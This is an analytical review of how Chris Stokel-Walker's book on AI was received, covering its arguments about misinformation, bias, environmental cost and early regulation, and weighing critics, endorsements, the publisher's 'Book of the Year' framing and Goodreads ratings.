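The book has separate chapters on misinformation, which is false regardless of intent, and disinformation, which people spread to deceive. In Ujaley's summary, AI-generated falsehood has to be cheap, plausible and easy to produce in bulk to do damage, but it doesn't have to be perfect. The image of the Pope in his coat met all three conditions. On the podcast, the host Coco Khan mentioned reading about popular Amazon cookbooks with invented authors and revolting recipes, and Stokel-Walker answered that people can earn a couple of pounds' profit on each copy. Buyers only have to believe in such a book until they have paid. Swaying an election is harder, because a false story has to reach the right voters and change what they do, and lower production costs solve neither problem.

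Bias is harder to notice. The publisher's description at The Portobello Bookshop refers to "coded bias" that can entrench racism, sexism and inequality. A model trained on human writing picks up the associations in it, including the unfair ones. In an article for Scientific American, Stokel-Walker covers a study in which ChatGPT reproduced gender bias in recommendation letters. A manager who writes or reads one flattering letter about a woman will see nothing wrong with it, because the pattern appears only when somebody compares many letters about men and women.

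The environmental chapter covers the energy, water and carbon behind data centres and chips, and Ujaley thinks it is one of the book's quieter strengths. Stokel-Walker told Crooked Media that asking ChatGPT twenty questions is like pouring a bottle of water down the drain, because data centres need water for cooling. His interviewer cited a "Cornell" study that put AI's worldwide water use at 6.6 billion cubic metres by 2027.

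Both numbers almost certainly come from researchers led by Shaolei Ren at the University of California, Riverside, whose paper appeared on a website that Cornell runs. The team's estimate of 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic metres was for water withdrawn from rivers and other sources, much of which goes back. The bottle was for roughly twenty to fifty questions to an older model, and included water used to generate the electricity. Newer systems may need much less water per question, or more if they do more computation for each answer.

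Stokel-Walker warned that such figures are academics' guesses. The companies mostly keep the real figures private, and he suspected they have something to hide. He also doubted their promise that AI will eventually save more energy than it consumes. Outsiders can't check the promise or his suspicion without the data, which is a good reason to make disclosure compulsory.

### Learning from social media

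According to Ujaley, the book ends with a blunt argument that governments let social media platforms grow for two decades before making them answer questions, and mustn't repeat this with AI, which will reach further into hospitals, schools, policing, immigration and the law. Stokel-Walker told Crooked Media that the difference in speed was to blame, because technology companies like to "move fast and break things", while governments move slowly and have to avoid breaking anything.

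The comparison fits the problem of dependence well. Once a hospital has rebuilt its procedures around a product, a regulator who restricts the product also disrupts the hospital. The comparison is also a reason to be wary of companies that ask for rules. Zuckerberg publicly called for new internet regulation in 2019, but Facebook could still fight the rules it disliked.

The comparison with social media works less well when it comes to why people keep using a product. People stay on a social network because their friends are there, so by the time its harms are obvious, leaving is hard. Someone who dislikes one chatbot can easily switch to another. Late regulation of AI may therefore have a better chance of working than late regulation of Facebook, at least for products that people use alone.

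Regulating a technology early is also difficult, for reasons the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, governments can change its course but don't know what it will do, and by the time they know, change is expensive. Amodei (2026) similarly argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the right AI policies were hard to design in the past few years, even where governments were willing, because AI's radical effects hadn't arrived and nobody knew what form they would take. As an AI executive, he has an obvious interest in excusing the delay, but the argument is reasonable. A 2019 law aimed at the AI of the day would probably have had many provisions on facial recognition and few on chatbots.

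Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the agency could enforce existing law more aggressively and hold AI companies liable for the harm their products cause. Liability doesn't require anyone to predict the harm, but it applies only after someone has been harmed.

The European Union has come closest to what the book recommends. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. These powers took effect less than four years after ChatGPT's release, whereas Facebook had been open to the public for almost seventeen years before the EU's main law on large platforms applied to it.

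Europe was quick partly because lawmakers started before they knew what they would need to regulate. The Commission's first draft, from April 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models, which turned out to be the most important development. But it gave lawmakers a text to amend, and negotiators added those rules after the models had become impossible to ignore. The final law also gives the regulator access to some of the missing environmental data. Many developers must record a model's known or estimated energy consumption and provide it on request, though they don't have to publish it. The Commission's new powers over models don't apply to an employer who stops hiring junior staff.

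## How was the book received?

Nikki Ferrell and Ujaley, who wrote the two longer reviews, both found Stokel-Walker's case for early regulation convincing. Ferrell, who teaches at Miami University in Ohio, called it "compelling" in a review for the IEEE Professional Communication Society, a body for people who write about technical subjects. Ujaley found the book's closing warning persuasive.

The book has had few other reviews. Most of the praise in its publicity comes from endorsements and a ranked list on a British technology news site. Most major newspapers don't seem to have reviewed it, and the 2026 Polish edition doesn't seem to have any reviews yet.

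### Two reviewers

Ferrell calls the book a "measured primer" despite its title. She likes the storytelling in the historical part, which includes the World Computer Chess Championships of the late 1980s and early 1990s. She also likes that Stokel-Walker presents opposing views on ethical questions and lets readers make up their own minds.

Ferrell also describes an argument from the last part of the book that independent developers are overtaking the big corporations with open-source AI. Anyone can copy it, so regulators who stop one tool will keep facing others. She says Stokel-Walker asks how governments can protect people in that situation but gives no definitive answer. That is a serious gap in a case for regulating quickly, because early rules would reach Midjourney much more easily than open-source software like So-Vits-SVC.

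Ujaley's review in Tech Observer, probably from 2026, is longer and more critical. He thinks the book is strong on history and on the incentives that lead companies to push AI into use. He says the best parts combine history with anecdote, such as the chapter on the Pope's coat. He argues that the AI image of the coat, one man's private joke, confused so many people because platforms and news media already rewarded speed and novelty.

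His main complaint is that the book tries to cover too many subjects. He lists eleven, from copyright to loneliness to "sovereign AI", the idea that a country should have its own AI systems instead of depending on foreign companies. He thinks the book covers some of them too quickly, and he would have given more room to coded bias and global inequality.

The book mentions the Global South, a loose name for the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America, in its later discussion of sovereign AI and of the text collections from which models learn a language. Ujaley wanted much more about countries such as India. A model trained mostly on English may work well for a Londoner and badly for a farmer who speaks Marathi. India also has national digital identity and payment systems with hundreds of millions of users, so a mistake in an AI system connected to them could harm far more people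 than a similar mistake in Britain. Ujaley was writing for Indian readers and Stokel-Walker mainly for British ones, but a book with "the World" in its title invites this complaint.

Ujaley also notices that Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, gets "little to no attention". He blames the speed of the field and doesn't think the omission weakens the historical argument. As far as the product goes, that seems right. Anthropic had released Claude more than a year before the book came out, but ChatGPT was far better known, and nobody could fairly expect Stokel-Walker to foresee how important its rival would become. Leaving out the company is a bigger loss. Its founders had left OpenAI, partly because of disagreements about safety, and that is relevant to the book's question of whether warnings about AI are sincere. (They then started a competitor, so a cynic can use the story as well.)

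Ujaley finds that some chapters read more like news dispatches than history. He thinks Stokel-Walker handles the crisis on OpenAI's board well, but expects future readers to treat that chapter as a snapshot. The board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and he returned within days, about six months before the book was published, so Stokel-Walker had little time to write anything more than that.

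### Third place, or Book of the Year?

In December 2024 the editor of UKTN ranked *How AI Ate the World* third among the year's ten best technology books, behind Dana Mattioli's *The Everything War* and Neil Lee's *Innovation for the Masses*. The editor called it "gloriously succinct", said that it covered the history, technology, business and politics of AI, and couldn't think of anything it had missed. The editor's only criticism was of the passage from ChatGPT.

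The editor had read several dozen technology books that year, so the ranking allows comparisons that a single review can't. It still reflects one person's taste, and it's hard to compare a primer on AI with an exposé of Amazon, which ranked slightly higher. The ranking is more useful for comparing books about AI. Stokel-Walker's placed highest among these, ahead of *AI Snake Oil*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which came fourth, and Madhumita Murgia's *Code Dependent*, about the people who do the low-paid work behind AI, which came eighth.

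The publisher, Canbury Press, describes the book as "UKTN Technology Book of the Year", which most people would take to mean that it won. UKTN doesn't seem to have given any award separate from its ranked list, where the book came third. Coles Books credits a sentence from that list to "UKTN Technology Book of the Year", so the phrase almost certainly refers to the list. If so, the publisher has presented third place as a win. The Portobello Bookshop uses the same phrase at the top of its page, but further down it correctly credits the quotation to "UKTN Best Technology Books of the Year". Canbury could truthfully have called the book UKTN's top AI book of 2024.

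Canbury's quotation from UKTN ends with the advice to give the book a try. The Portobello Bookshop quotes one more sentence, stopping just before the editor raises the "only one problem". Publishers routinely leave out criticism like this. Here the criticism is minor compared with the praise, so omitting it misleads people much less than the book's title does.

### The Telegraph and the endorsements

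The Daily Telegraph called the book "an excellent starter" for people who want some insight into how AI works and why it is likely to shape their lives. Only this sentence is available, from the publisher's publicity, and booksellers and Simon & Schuster's trade listing repeat it. It may come from a full review or a two-line notice, and, as with the UKTN quotation, a reservation that followed may have been left out.

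The other remarks on The Portobello Bookshop's page are mostly endorsements. Publishers usually collect these before publication and print the ones they like, so hostile ones are unlikely to appear. They do show that people with reputations to protect were willing to attach their names to the book. Sasha Luccioni finds it witty and engaging and recommends it to everyone on the planet. Azeem Azhar, who writes the technology newsletter Exponential View, says it captures the key issues and concerns. Harry Law is more specific, praising its attention to characters and relationships and to what automation means for people living through it. None of them vouches for the book's accuracy, which matters because it mistakenly called Benjamin Franklin a US president.

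Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, is the only endorser with a reservation. He calls the book a "wild, brilliant ride" and essential reading, whether or not one agrees with the author's solutions. He may have disagreed with some of them, or he may just have been careful, as former officials often are when a book recommends policy.

Martin's claim to have found solutions is a little surprising, since neither Ferrell nor Bethany Dark found firm answers, and he doesn't name the solutions he means. Most likely the book is firm that governments should act early but much less firm about what they should do, which would make all three descriptions fair.

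The summary service getAbstract gives the book 8 out of 10 and labels it "Comprehensive", "Background" and "Engaging". The paragraph under "Recommendation" is a short history of AI and doesn't mention the book. The company sells access to its summary, so it has a reason to recommend the book.

### Readers on Goodreads

By February 2026 the book had 40 ratings on Goodreads, with an average of 4.1 stars out of five. Fourteen people gave it five stars and twenty gave it four, together 85 per cent of the ratings. Three people gave it three stars, two gave it two, and one gave it one.

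This average is good but unremarkable, because people mostly choose books they expect to like, and averages near 4 are common on the site. It also rests on only forty ratings, so ten new readers who hated the book could lower it to about 3.5. The written reviews are more informative, though there are only ten and one is an advertisement for image-processing software.

Several readers were pleased with the book. Gisela RC found it accessible and wanted to give it to the next person who says that technology shouldn't be political. A cybersecurity student admired how critical it was and thought it highlighted "every danger of AI", which is hard to reconcile with Ferrell's description of it as "measured". Andrew Pratley concluded that current systems can't think and resemble a more sophisticated form of predictive text, a view that was easier to hold in September 2024 than it is now. Another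 reader was frightened that the singularity (the point at which AI would outrun human control or understanding) was close, then decided that worrying about it was useless. People bring their own opinions to any book about AI, but the range of reactions also fits Dark's remark that Stokel-Walker leaves readers to interpret the material for themselves.

Dark read the book after hearing Stokel-Walker on Pod Save the UK, hoping it would help her decide how to use AI or oppose it. She thought the opening quarter, from Turing to Altman, was excellent, but found the rest a series of "brief, tenuously-linked vignettes" with too little depth. Navdeep Pundhir was much ruder, calling it a bad book whose one star was for the quick history in the first third. He dismissed the rest as a random collection of articles about people using chatbots.

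The two reviewers disagree completely about how good the book is, but they think it weakens at nearly the same point. Ujaley makes a similar complaint about overcrowding. When three people with such different opinions of the book notice the same weakness, it is probably real, and the 4.1 average rating is only weak evidence against it. But the weakness doesn't spoil the book for everyone. Ferrell read the same chapters without complaint and liked how they combined well-known figures in AI with ordinary people.

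### The defence that it is an introduction

Ujaley answers some of these criticisms by saying that the book is introductory and valuable for its synthesis. He says readers who want deep computer science or a rigorous philosophy of machine intelligence should look elsewhere, but he doesn't consider this a major flaw. UKTN's editor likewise recommended it as a primer for newcomers, and Canbury sells it as a "start here" guide. Only Ferrell recommends it to AI scholars as well as casual readers. A scholar might enjoy the anecdotes but would probably learn little about the technology, because the book leaves out the mathematics.

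The defence answers the charge of shallowness well. Dark wanted more engagement with scholarship, but a beginner who has just learned what a neural network is may not be ready for a dispute between researchers about how to measure bias in one. The defence also partly excuses the lack of conclusions. Ferrell mentions the question of how large a role governments should have in regulating AI. People who agree on all the facts can still disagree about that, so an author may reasonably set out the positions and stop. Whether rules can work when anyone can copy the software is more a question of evidence, and a beginner needs the author's judgement on it more than an expert does.

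Being an introduction doesn't excuse the book's disconnected chapters, because newcomers, unlike experts, depend on the author to connect separate pieces on copyright, loneliness and chips. Nor does it quite answer Ujaley's complaint about bias and global inequality. An introduction has to leave things out, but Stokel-Walker mostly chose to include everything and keep it short. UKTN's editor praised the book for missing nothing and Ujaley called it overcrowded, but both were describing that decision.

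Lack of space may be only part of the problem. By Bookswagon's page numbers, the later chapters average about ten pages, as do the historical ones that Dark and Pundhir preferred. The historical chapters follow a chronology, so a reader who finishes the one on the transformer can see why Microsoft comes next. A chapter on bias doesn't lead to one on the environment in the same way. Longer chapters would have given Ujaley the depth he wanted, but Dark would still have needed an argument connecting them.
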